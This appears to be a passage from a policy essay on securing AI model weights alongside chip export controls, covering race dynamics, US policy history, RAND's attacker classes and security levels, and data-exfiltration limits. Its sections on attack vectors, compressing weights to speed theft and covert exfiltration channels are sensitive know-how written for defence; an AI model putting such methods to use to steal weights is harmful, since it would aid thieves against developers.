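But comparisons between open and closed models usually cover only released models, and companies hold back some of their most capable systems. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, for defensive security work. Someone who stole a model like this would gain more than the published gap suggests, because they would have it before the defenders had finished that work.

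Another reply is that the gap is short partly because closed models leak. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on extracting capabilities from American models, as the House Homeland Security Committee believes, stopping the extraction would make their open models fall further behind. The present gap would then understate the lead that effective secrecy could preserve. However, securing the weights wouldn't stop this copying, because it works through the answers a model gives its users.

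The supply of open models may also shrink. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict deploying language models it deems "world-leading" overseas. These changes would mainly affect foreigners, since Alibaba still has Qwen's weights. They therefore weaken the open-weight objection only slightly when the rival is China, and more when the concern is a criminal group or a small state that depends on models others publish.

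Secrecy can't recover weights that are already public. It can protect only newer models, and each only until an open model matches it. However, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### Whether better security would speed up a race

The argument so far assumes that preserving a lead is desirable. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* questions this by comparing two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) could dominate all the others, so each would have a strong reason to get there first. Better security moves the world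 towards the second extreme.

Jordan also gives evidence against this reasoning. States can almost certainly steal models from the leading developers already, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. If the risk of theft discouraged investment, investors should have been much more cautious. The inference limit may explain why they weren't, since a thief with few chips can't take many of OpenAI's customers. Jordan sets misuse aside and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

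Gan (2026) makes this argument mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's economic model, three AI labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its systems more capable. Each has an incentive to go faster than the labs would choose together, because speed improves its own chances of winning the prize and because it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates.

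With Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the resulting difference in the probability of catastrophe if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 44% if it is 25%.

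Gan then considers perfect leakiness, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the race would end. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all of the danger its own work added. On this account, the labs would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

The numbers don't measure how strong the contest is, because Gan chose the labs' sensitivity to the prize to make them race at an assumed speed. The result also depends on all the labs sharing everything immediately. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Theft is even further from this ideal, because the thief learns what the leader knows and publishes nothing in return. The thief can therefore still hope to win, and the leader has reason to fear that it will.

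That fear could make a leader hurry. Suppose it needs eight months to turn its current model into a far more powerful one. By its most cautious estimate, its rival needs at least 12 months to build an equivalent of the current model and 10 more to build the successor. The leader can then count on 22 months, and could spend 14 of them on safety testing or on negotiating with the rival. If the rival steals the current model, it may need only 10 months to build the successor, which leaves the leader two to spare. The leader may decide not to risk using even those. *AI Security Priorities* likewise says that stolen weights could make race dynamics worse.

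Secrecy also carries a risk, because a rival that can't tell how far ahead the leader is may assume the worst and speed up, or put more effort into stealing. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* considers a merger of the West's leading efforts, which would probably make their weights harder to steal but might prompt China to try harder. It doesn't conclude whether a merger would increase or reduce racing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in simulation games of an AI race. The games are evidence of what players expect rivals to do, and those expectations drive a race.

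An agreement to slow down AI development may depend on good security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that to monitor inference, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model. They could do this only if the weights stayed in a small number of known data centres, and other parties to the agreement would need to be able to confirm that the weights were secure. If copies had already leaked, inspectors could not be sure they had found them all.

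Nobody has measured how security affects racing, and the evidence is mostly thought experiments. Investors have put huge sums into poorly protected companies, which suggests that the risk of theft isn't slowing the race much today. If so, better security wouldn't speed it up much. Security would also matter most late in a race, when a leader with a secure advantage could slow down without losing its lead, though it might not choose to.

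### When the conclusion holds

There is strong evidence that more chips lead to more capable AI, but that alone doesn't mean a country needs secrecy. It needs secrecy only if a rival can use what leaks and couldn't soon have had it anyway. Whether a rival can use it depends on what the government wants its chip controls to achieve.

The conclusion that a lead in chips can be lost through leaks is weakest for controls meant to limit how much AI a rival can use, for example in its armed forces or across its economy. These controls would keep much of their effect even if every weight file leaked, because the rival would still be short of chips to run the models.

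The case for keeping model weights secret is much stronger if the aim is to keep a rival from getting a particular dangerous ability at all. A rival with one stolen copy and a few dozen chips could defeat such a policy, however large the leader's advantage in chips. But secrecy works only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability, which currently seems to take months.

If a government mainly wants its developers to keep building better models than a rival's, a single theft of weights is a temporary setback. A steady leak of methods does more damage because it leaves the leader with only its advantage in chips. That advantage is still considerable, so chip controls would be weaker but not useless. Secrecy helps most when a rival with many chips would need years to make the leader's discoveries itself, and very little when it would need only weeks.

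It is unclear whether developers can prevent such leaks. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks that protecting weights from sophisticated state attackers is sometimes worth the effort, while others consider it impossible or think it would harm research too much. If the pessimists are right, a government that relies on chip controls should expect its rival to obtain the models eventually, and should value the controls mainly for limiting how widely the rival can use those models.

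## How policy agendas came to pair chip controls with lab security

The US government first asked AI companies to protect their models in 2023, the same year it tightened its chip controls, but it treated the two as separate policies. Over the next two years, researchers combined the two for different purposes, each of which requires a different kind of security. Some wanted to stop China from catching up, while others wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or to make an international agreement enforceable.

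### Promises and reporting duties in 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased model weights. They would treat those weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it for their work, and store them in a suitably secure environment. The White House called weights the most essential part of an AI system and wanted companies to release them only intentionally and after considering the risks.

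The commitments did not address chip exports. They also set no particular level of protection and made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, brought chips and weights into one reporting scheme. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed, had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

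The order used compute mainly to identify the companies whose models might be dangerous enough to need watching. It didn't rest on the idea that leaks would undermine chip controls. It also didn't specify how good the protection had to be, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting weak security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

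### Why control of chips began to look insufficient

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that governments should do much more to govern compute than restrict chip exports. They discussed an international chip registry, reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and hardware that would let a risky run start only if several parties agreed.

Their view that trained models are much harder to control than chips implies a need for lab security, because controlling chips determines who can make a model but not who ends up with one. Yet the paper's summary of the risks and limits of compute governance doesn't list weight theft. It lists progress in algorithms and hardware, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute, and the incentives controls create to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

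The summary mentions leaks only as a risk that compute governance creates. A government that monitors chips learns sensitive information about how companies use them, and that information could leak. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggested using monitoring methods that preserve privacy and exempting small-scale computing.

Progress in algorithms may be the most serious of these limits, because it means chip controls will eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the training-compute threshold for oversight. Eventually developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor, and control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

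The range of estimates makes that date very uncertain. If a dangerous model today needed a thousand times as much compute as an unmonitored cluster could provide, the gap would close in just over six years at the slowest estimated rate and in under two years at the fastest.

Ansari points out that developers can also stay under a compute threshold, without waiting for better methods, by distilling an existing model or fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the initial training, so a regulator who counts training operations would miss a group that steals a frontier model and adapts it. Weight security directly supports compute governance by making that theft harder.

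*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a research agenda that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues published in July 2024, treated security as a category of its own. It grouped problems by what regulators and developers need to do, such as assess, verify or secure something, and by whether the object is data, compute, a model or its deployment. The security category placed tamper-resistant chips close to the prevention of model theft. The agenda covered chips both as something to control and as a tool for security, since special hardware can shield a model while it runs. It set out research questions but did not address how much protection to require or who should pay for it.

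### Protecting methods before weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct comparison between chip controls and secrecy in June 2024. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that protecting the labs' methods was most urgent. In his view, stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would do little for China, and weight security would become critical only once a model approached artificial general intelligence. But labs were already working out the methods for such a model, and if those leaked in 2024, securing the finished weights in 2027 would come too late.

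Aschenbrenner estimated that AI methods improve roughly threefold a year, and the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He guessed that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs by perhaps a factor of three, so a year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls. He thought American secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute over the following years.

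At a threefold gain per year, reaching the hundredfold figure would take about four years, and Chinese researchers would have to find almost none of these methods themselves in that time. If they made half the progress on their own, measured in orders of magnitude, the secrets would be equivalent to only ten times as much compute.

Another of his arguments depends less on these numbers. Labs were running out of text to train on, and he expected that more compute alone would stop producing better models. A lab that found a way past this "data wall", perhaps through reinforcement learning or artificial training data, could keep improving its models, while a rival without the new method would be stuck however many chips it had. On this view, a leak of the method could let the rival keep improving too.

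Aschenbrenner asked the labs to start with ordinary good practice. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, so he thought AI labs could keep theirs. Probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet them, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely.

Aschenbrenner thought protection from a determined state would need the government. He wanted the data centres that train and run models cut off from outside networks, security clearances for staff, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency. He cited a security expert who believed that even after a private crash programme on security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the probability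 down to single digits. But Aschenbrenner admitted he couldn't say exactly what such security would require, and he called RAND's 2024 report on weight security, with its five levels of protection, the best public guide.

Critics say such measures would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors, but that the country would be much better off keeping research at 90% speed than losing its whole advantage. His argument is persuasive if nearly everything leaks at once, but the slowdown matters more if rivals learn only some of the secrets, and learn them late.

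Other critics expect the United States to stay ahead even if its secrets leak. Aschenbrenner doubts this because China might build power plants and data centres faster. He also thinks the size of the lead matters for safety, because one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, while one or two months would not.

Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026. This is difficult to check. He cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google, and an American jury has since convicted the man. But that theft took place in 2022 and 2023, before he made the forecast, so it shows only that a leading lab could lose secrets. Aschenbrenner also expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap in 2026 is much shorter, but leaked methods are only one of several possible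 explanations.

### Keeping weights where inspectors can find them

A different reason for securing weights comes from research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart, considers how the United States and China, for example, might do this.

Controlling chips can help inspectors verify limits on training. A large training run uses many chip-hours, so if inspectors know where the chips are and can account for most of the hours, too few may be left for a secret run. Chip export controls make this easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

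Some agreements would instead limit how countries use a finished model. They might forbid its use in designing weapons, or require a filter that blocks certain requests. Counting chips does little to find hidden copies of a model, so the most promising solution in the report is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a few monitored data centres.

A lab normally protects its model weights against outsiders and disloyal staff. Under an international agreement, the weights must also be protected from the government that hosts the data centre, which might copy them to a secret site and run the model there without restrictions. The security must therefore withstand the people who operate it, and the other side must be able to confirm that it does. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could work on this security together.

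They also considered ways to keep track of copies without confining the weights:

- A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but those chips might not be secure enough to resist a state.
- A small part of each calculation, such as one layer of the model, could take place in a monitored centre while the rest ran anywhere. This would fail if someone managed to reproduce the missing part.
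- Governments could put restrictions on nearly every AI chip in the world. That would be very difficult, and probably infeasible if the model could run on consumer hardware.

Scher and Thiergart rate confining weights to known data centres as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years of work. The estimate is rough, and no pair of rival states has tried the mechanism. Confining weights also doesn't keep training methods from leaking. A country that had signed an agreement could still use leaked techniques to train a new model in secret with less compute than inspectors expected, and they name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties for verification.

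The report also mentions that chip export controls and weight security, which could support an international agreement, could instead replace one. If strong export controls and very strong weight security preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate frontier AI through domestic law without worrying, at least in the short term, that someone abroad would develop it anyway.

### Terrorists, rivals and open models

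Meanwhile, the US government was moving towards treating AI models as national assets. *AI Security Priorities* records that an October 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration called protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority". Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule put chips and the weights of advanced closed models under one set of export controls.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also pairs chip security with weight security, but mainly to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They base their proposal on the control of weapons of mass destruction, where states restrict ingredients such as uranium and keep the relevant knowledge secret. Governments would track high-end chips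 and stop smuggling, perhaps using chips that report their location. They would also protect the weights of the most advanced models and encourage companies to stop customers from misusing the models.

All states, including China, have an interest in keeping such models from terrorists, so this reason for pairing chip controls with lab security doesn't depend on an American lead. Against terrorists, though, export controls offer less protection than lab security, because they are unlikely to keep a group from getting the few chips it needs to run a stolen model. Chip security would mainly stop such a group from training a powerful model itself or running one on a large scale.

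Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between rival great powers. They expect a state that tries to dominate the world with AI to face sabotage from its rivals, which could use cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, strike its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if rivals can find out what a state is doing and disrupt it, so the strategy includes espionage and more transparency about data centres.

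If Aschenbrenner's plan made American labs impenetrable to Chinese intelligence, China could not easily tell whether a dangerous project was under way, and it would have fewer ways to stop one short of a physical attack. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore easier to combine with security that keeps out terrorists than with security that keeps out every state.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate problems with a clear technical solution from those that need continual adjustment. Labs can patch known flaws in their computers, and chip designers can add location features to firmware, the basic software built into a chip. It is much harder to detect disloyal insiders, prevent employees from leaking a model out of conviction, or protect secrets without making researchers less productive. Governments also have no simple way to make sure that old chips are out of use, and the strategy leaves all these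 problems open.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers chip controls and lab security in separate parts. On chips, it recommends exploring location verification to catch diversion and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. On security, it calls for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their innovations against hackers and insiders, and for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Both sets of measures are meant to support American leadership. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the plan warns against adversaries "free-riding" on American innovation, which could apply to a stolen model as well as a diverted chip.

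The plan doesn't require private labs to meet any particular security standard. It also encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone, including foreign rivals, can download. That may be a sensible way to spread American technology, but it leaves the government without a clear rule for when a model is important enough to keep secret.

### What security experts ranked highest in 2026

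By July 2026, 12 authors from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations had produced *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field of AI security. It draws on more than 20 experts. The researchers invited 30 people to early interviews, and ideas from the five who accepted helped them draw up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, where they added more projects and rated each for importance. Seven others estimated how much effort the projects would take.

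The table lists the ten priorities rated most important. Cost-effectiveness is importance divided by effort and by the number of existing projects plus one, so it is lower for tasks that are difficult or that others are already working on. Information sharing combines several of the rated projects, and its scores are those for sharing government intelligence with AI labs.

| Rank | Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
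|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.0 | 0.12 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.5 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Auditing of AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
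| 8 | Secure weight module | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | 35.2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |

The ranking is less reliable than its decimal scores make it look. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the highest rating counted ten times as much as the next one. If one of the 14 participants had raised a project's rating from 4 to 5, its average would have gone up by more than six points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. The researchers recruited largely through their professional networks, and half of the workshop participants came from industry.

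The top priority is a deterrence strategy that would tell other states what to expect if they stole weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. The United States might threaten sanctions or diplomatic consequences while keeping its detailed plans classified. At present, an attacker may reasonably think that stealing from a private company will bring few consequences. But the government often finds it easier to identify an attacker than to prove its case in public. Declaring certain models vital national assets would also show attackers which ones are worth stealing. The agenda notes that no government office is currently responsible for developing such a strategy.

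Confidential computing protects weights in use by running the model in an isolated part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. A secure weight module would go further by holding the weights and running the model in a dedicated, tamper-resistant device with no general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. According to the agenda, such a device could also support international verification by giving other countries better reason to believe that the weights hadn't moved. A complete module is probably several years from production, and it wouldn't stop someone from distilling the model through its answers.

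Both hardware projects score very poorly on cost-effectiveness. The best score, 2.29, went to an online collection of security resources, which the workshop rated only 8.8 for importance. A funder seeking quick returns would choose quite different projects than a government would if it wanted to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The agenda discloses that several of its authors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI labs and governments, and two of them own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links the two companies to five of the ten priorities in the table: the two on AI agents and those on partnerships, auditing and formal verification.

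The disclosure doesn't name the deterrence strategy, confidential computing or the secure weight module. But Irregular, under its former name Pattern Labs, co-wrote a 2025 paper on confidential computing with Anthropic, and the agenda cites it as evidence that leading labs consider the technology essential. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and had them look for bias, and the importance ratings came from workshop participants. These safeguards make deliberate distortion less likely, but they can't remove security specialists' tendency to rate security projects highly.

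None of the agenda's 18 priority areas concerns chip export controls. The agenda justifies protecting weights by citing the billions of dollars that go into them, their possible military and economic value, and the damage someone could do with an unrestricted copy.

### Weaker chip controls or more valuable models

The documents give two reasons for security's rise on the policy agenda: models were becoming more dangerous and more valuable, and chip controls were weakening. The first fits the order of events better. The White House obtained the companies' promises in July 2023, three months before it tightened the chip rules, and Aschenbrenner praised those rules as prescient. The Action Plan also came out months before President Trump approved H200 sales to China, so that recent loosening can't explain how the concern began.

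The commitments and the executive order concentrated on weights, which makes more sense if officials were worried about someone obtaining a valuable or dangerous finished model than if their main worry was the weakening of chip controls. Researchers already knew in 2023 that better methods would weaken those controls, but to address that problem it would have made sense to protect methods first, because leaked methods let a rival do more with the chips it has. Aschenbrenner is the clearest exception, since he explicitly compared the value of secret methods with the effect of export controls.

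This evidence shows how people justified their proposals, which may differ from what persuaded officials to act. The absence of chip controls from the 2026 agenda is weak evidence, because its participants were asked about security, not trade policy.

Chip controls still affect how much lab security matters. They make a lead in AI an explicit aim of American policy, and a country that can't buy enough chips has more reason to steal models that others have trained. Loosening the controls doesn't remove the need for secrecy, since a developer with more chips can do more with leaked methods.

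## How model weights are stolen and how they are protected

Most later work on weight security uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), the RAND report that Aschenbrenner called the best public guide. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists the ways into a lab, sorts attackers into five classes and describes what it would take to stop each class.

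### Ways to reach the weights

The list contains 38 "attack vectors", or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. The group accepted a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. It also included some newer methods, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to work.

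Nevo and colleagues sort the 38 attack methods into nine categories, four of which concern ordinary computer security. Attackers can exploit software flaws to run their own code on a company's machines. They can obtain a real user's credentials, often by deceiving that person. They can also find a weakness in the system that checks credentials, or bypass that system altogether, for instance because someone misconfigured a server or left a less protected copy of the weights elsewhere.

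Another category, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with components that developers download from others, and copying a model using its answers.

The other four categories extend beyond the lab's own software. Attackers may eavesdrop on connections or pick up signals that equipment gives off by accident. They may enter a building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

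Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. The theft of data from LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

### Who the attackers are

Nevo and colleagues define five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused these definitions in 2026 for their separate scale of insight security.

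| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
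| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

OC3 includes both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders fit the category awkwardly, since a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars and far fewer than ten accomplices, but already has access to sensitive systems.

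The experts then estimated how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). One vector is finding and exploiting a "zero-day", a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. It scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3 and 5 for both OC4 and OC5. An amateur would probably fail, a crime syndicate would have a 60–80% chance, and a leading state would very likely succeed.

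In these scores, an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A real theft usually takes several such steps, so the scores don't give the probability that the weights will be stolen. They also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, so attacks on a well-protected lab should be less likely to succeed.

But each score covers only one attempt, and the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded.

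Nevo and colleagues also warn that they may have underestimated the strongest attackers. Many national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An attack's budget can also understate the attacker's capability, because a state that has already paid for its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. The experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, than about the weaker ones.

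States can steal weights through physical access or through people as well as by hacking, so a lab with excellent software engineers could still lose its weights. Nine of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC5, and six of those nine depend on physical access or on people. For example, experts gave an OC5 operation more than an 80% chance of getting its own candidate hired, compared with at most 20% for a crime syndicate.

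### What each security level adds

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. SL3, for example, should stop OC3 operations. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard commercial security, such as multifactor login, regular updates and access logs |
| SL2 | The same basics applied everywhere, weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security tests |
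| SL3 | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises so quickly because a state may have a good chance of defeating any single one. If an attacker had an 80% chance of defeating each layer, and the layers were independent, it would get through two layers 64% of the time, four 41% and eight 17%. If one flaw affected several layers, the extra ones would add much less protection.

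RAND also makes weaker claims about the top of the scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while people could plausibly claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

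In August 2026, RAND followed the outline of SL3 with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which sets out 262 detailed controls. RAND's researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that the researchers consider highly feasible, close to the 29 that scored above 1 for OC3 in 2024. RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

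The 2024 benchmarks were explicitly not a complete standard, so two labs could both claim to meet SL3 and mean different things. An auditor can check a lab against a list of specific controls. Many security professionals will know the format of the NIST catalogue because US government agencies already use it.

If RAND's timetable is right, reaching SL3 depends mainly on money and management's attention, since it needs no new technology. But the estimate comes from the people who designed the controls, and a lab with poor basic security could take longer.

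SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disloyal staff, so it is not enough to protect a lead over a rival state. Some of its measures would still hinder spies. For example, if few employees can read the weights, a state gains less from bribing an employee or taking over a laptop.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

A developer may use a model in five settings: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to customers, and installations that another organisation runs. Each can create more copies of the weights, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. In the 2024 scores, less secure copies give a crime syndicate a roughly even chance of making progress and a leading state a chance of more than 80%.

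RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access. Many other measures depend on this, because a security team can't limit who reads the weights, or notice when someone moves them, if it doesn't know where all the copies are.

Most employees can work with a model, and even fine-tune it, through an interface that never returns the weights. SL3 requires such interfaces to offer only simple forms of access and to contain as little outside code as possible, because each additional function could have a flaw. It also calls for measures such as having more than one person approve sensitive operations.

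Some of the experts insisted on cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. With good interfaces, employees who lose direct access can still do most of their work, so the disagreement matters less.

Brundage notes that flawed interface designs have sometimes let outsiders steal parts of a model, but he considers this a solvable technical problem. He suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for well-documented, open-source designs that several companies could use.

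### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect model weights stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a chip has to calculate with the actual numbers, so an ordinary server decrypts the weights before running the model. Anyone who controls that server can then read them.

Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside an isolated part of the processor. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner of the weights checks the hardware's cryptographic proof that it is genuine and running the approved program. A developer could then run its model in another company's data centre without trusting all of that company's staff.

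This protection depends on the chip and on the approved program. If the program has a flaw that lets it output the weights, isolating it from the rest of the machine doesn't help. Someone with physical access might also attack the chip itself. The experts gave an OC5 operation a 40–60% chance of getting past physical hardware security, and an OC4 operation 20–40%.

RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was a strategic next step. It wasn't ready for commercial use, but they expected it to be feasible soon. A year later, Brundage reported that the available features couldn't yet handle models as large as the ones companies serve, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. Confidential computing's high ranking in *AI Security Priorities* suggests that much work remained in 2026.

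### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model have to travel over a network if a remote attacker is to obtain them, and their size makes this slow. The time a transfer takes is

time = size / rate.

Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The file is then 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 22,400 seconds, or about six hours. The table shows how much longer it takes on slower connections.

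| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 2.8 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 6 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.6 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 26 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 8.5 months |

A limit on the outgoing data rate gives the defender more time to detect a theft, although theft remains possible. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, it would miss a six-hour theft about 99% of the time but a 26-day theft only about 26% of the time.

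A thief can transfer model weights faster by compressing them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cut the time from months to days. A developer should therefore set its limit on outgoing data well below what the weights' uncompressed size suggests.

An intruder who has taken over a server may be able to switch off a limit in its software, so SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit. Every route by which data could leave the building needs attention too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that attackers could move weights through covert channels or through the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines.

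Ordinary data centres aren't set up for this kind of monitoring. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards don't define weights as critical data. The fast networks that connect AI chips also lack points where a security system could inspect and block traffic.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying model weights out of the building on a storage device. SL4 therefore bans unauthorised devices and requires more guards, and SL5 adds supervision of everyone with access.

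Some of RAND's experts considered rate limits extremely useful, with little loss of convenience. Others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views make sense if the experts had different products in mind, because a limit has to be high enough for each product's customers to get the answers they pay for.

### Why serving many customers makes SL4 and SL5 costly

If each user of a text service receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, a data centre with a million users would send out 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a 2.8-terabyte file of model weights would take 93 days to send. With 100 million users, the data centre would send out 3 terabytes a day, and the file could leave in less than a day. Services that send images, audio and video would need a still higher limit on outgoing data.

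Dividing the 100 million users among ten data centres would lower the data rate each one needs. The file would then take just over nine days to leave any one of them. But the developer would have at least ten copies to protect instead of one, and attackers could choose the weakest site. SL4 and SL5 would also require guards, specialised equipment and inspections at all ten.

Customers also expect the service to be available at all times, but SL5 puts security ahead of availability. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, and they have no way to recover a lost encryption key. SL5 also requires the model to take the same time over every answer, so that the timing reveals nothing about the weights. A customer with an easy question might therefore wait as long as one with a hard question.

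The deepest conflict is between SL5's network isolation and the internet connection that a public service needs. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In 2024 RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing the kind of hardware that *AI Security Priorities* calls a secure weight module.

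These problems are much smaller for a model that only the developer's own researchers use. A lab with a few thousand employees can keep such a model in one or two buildings and allow far less data to leave. It can also shut the system down for a day without losing customers. Strong security is therefore most practical for unreleased models, which rivals also have the most to gain from stealing.

### The SL5 Task Force

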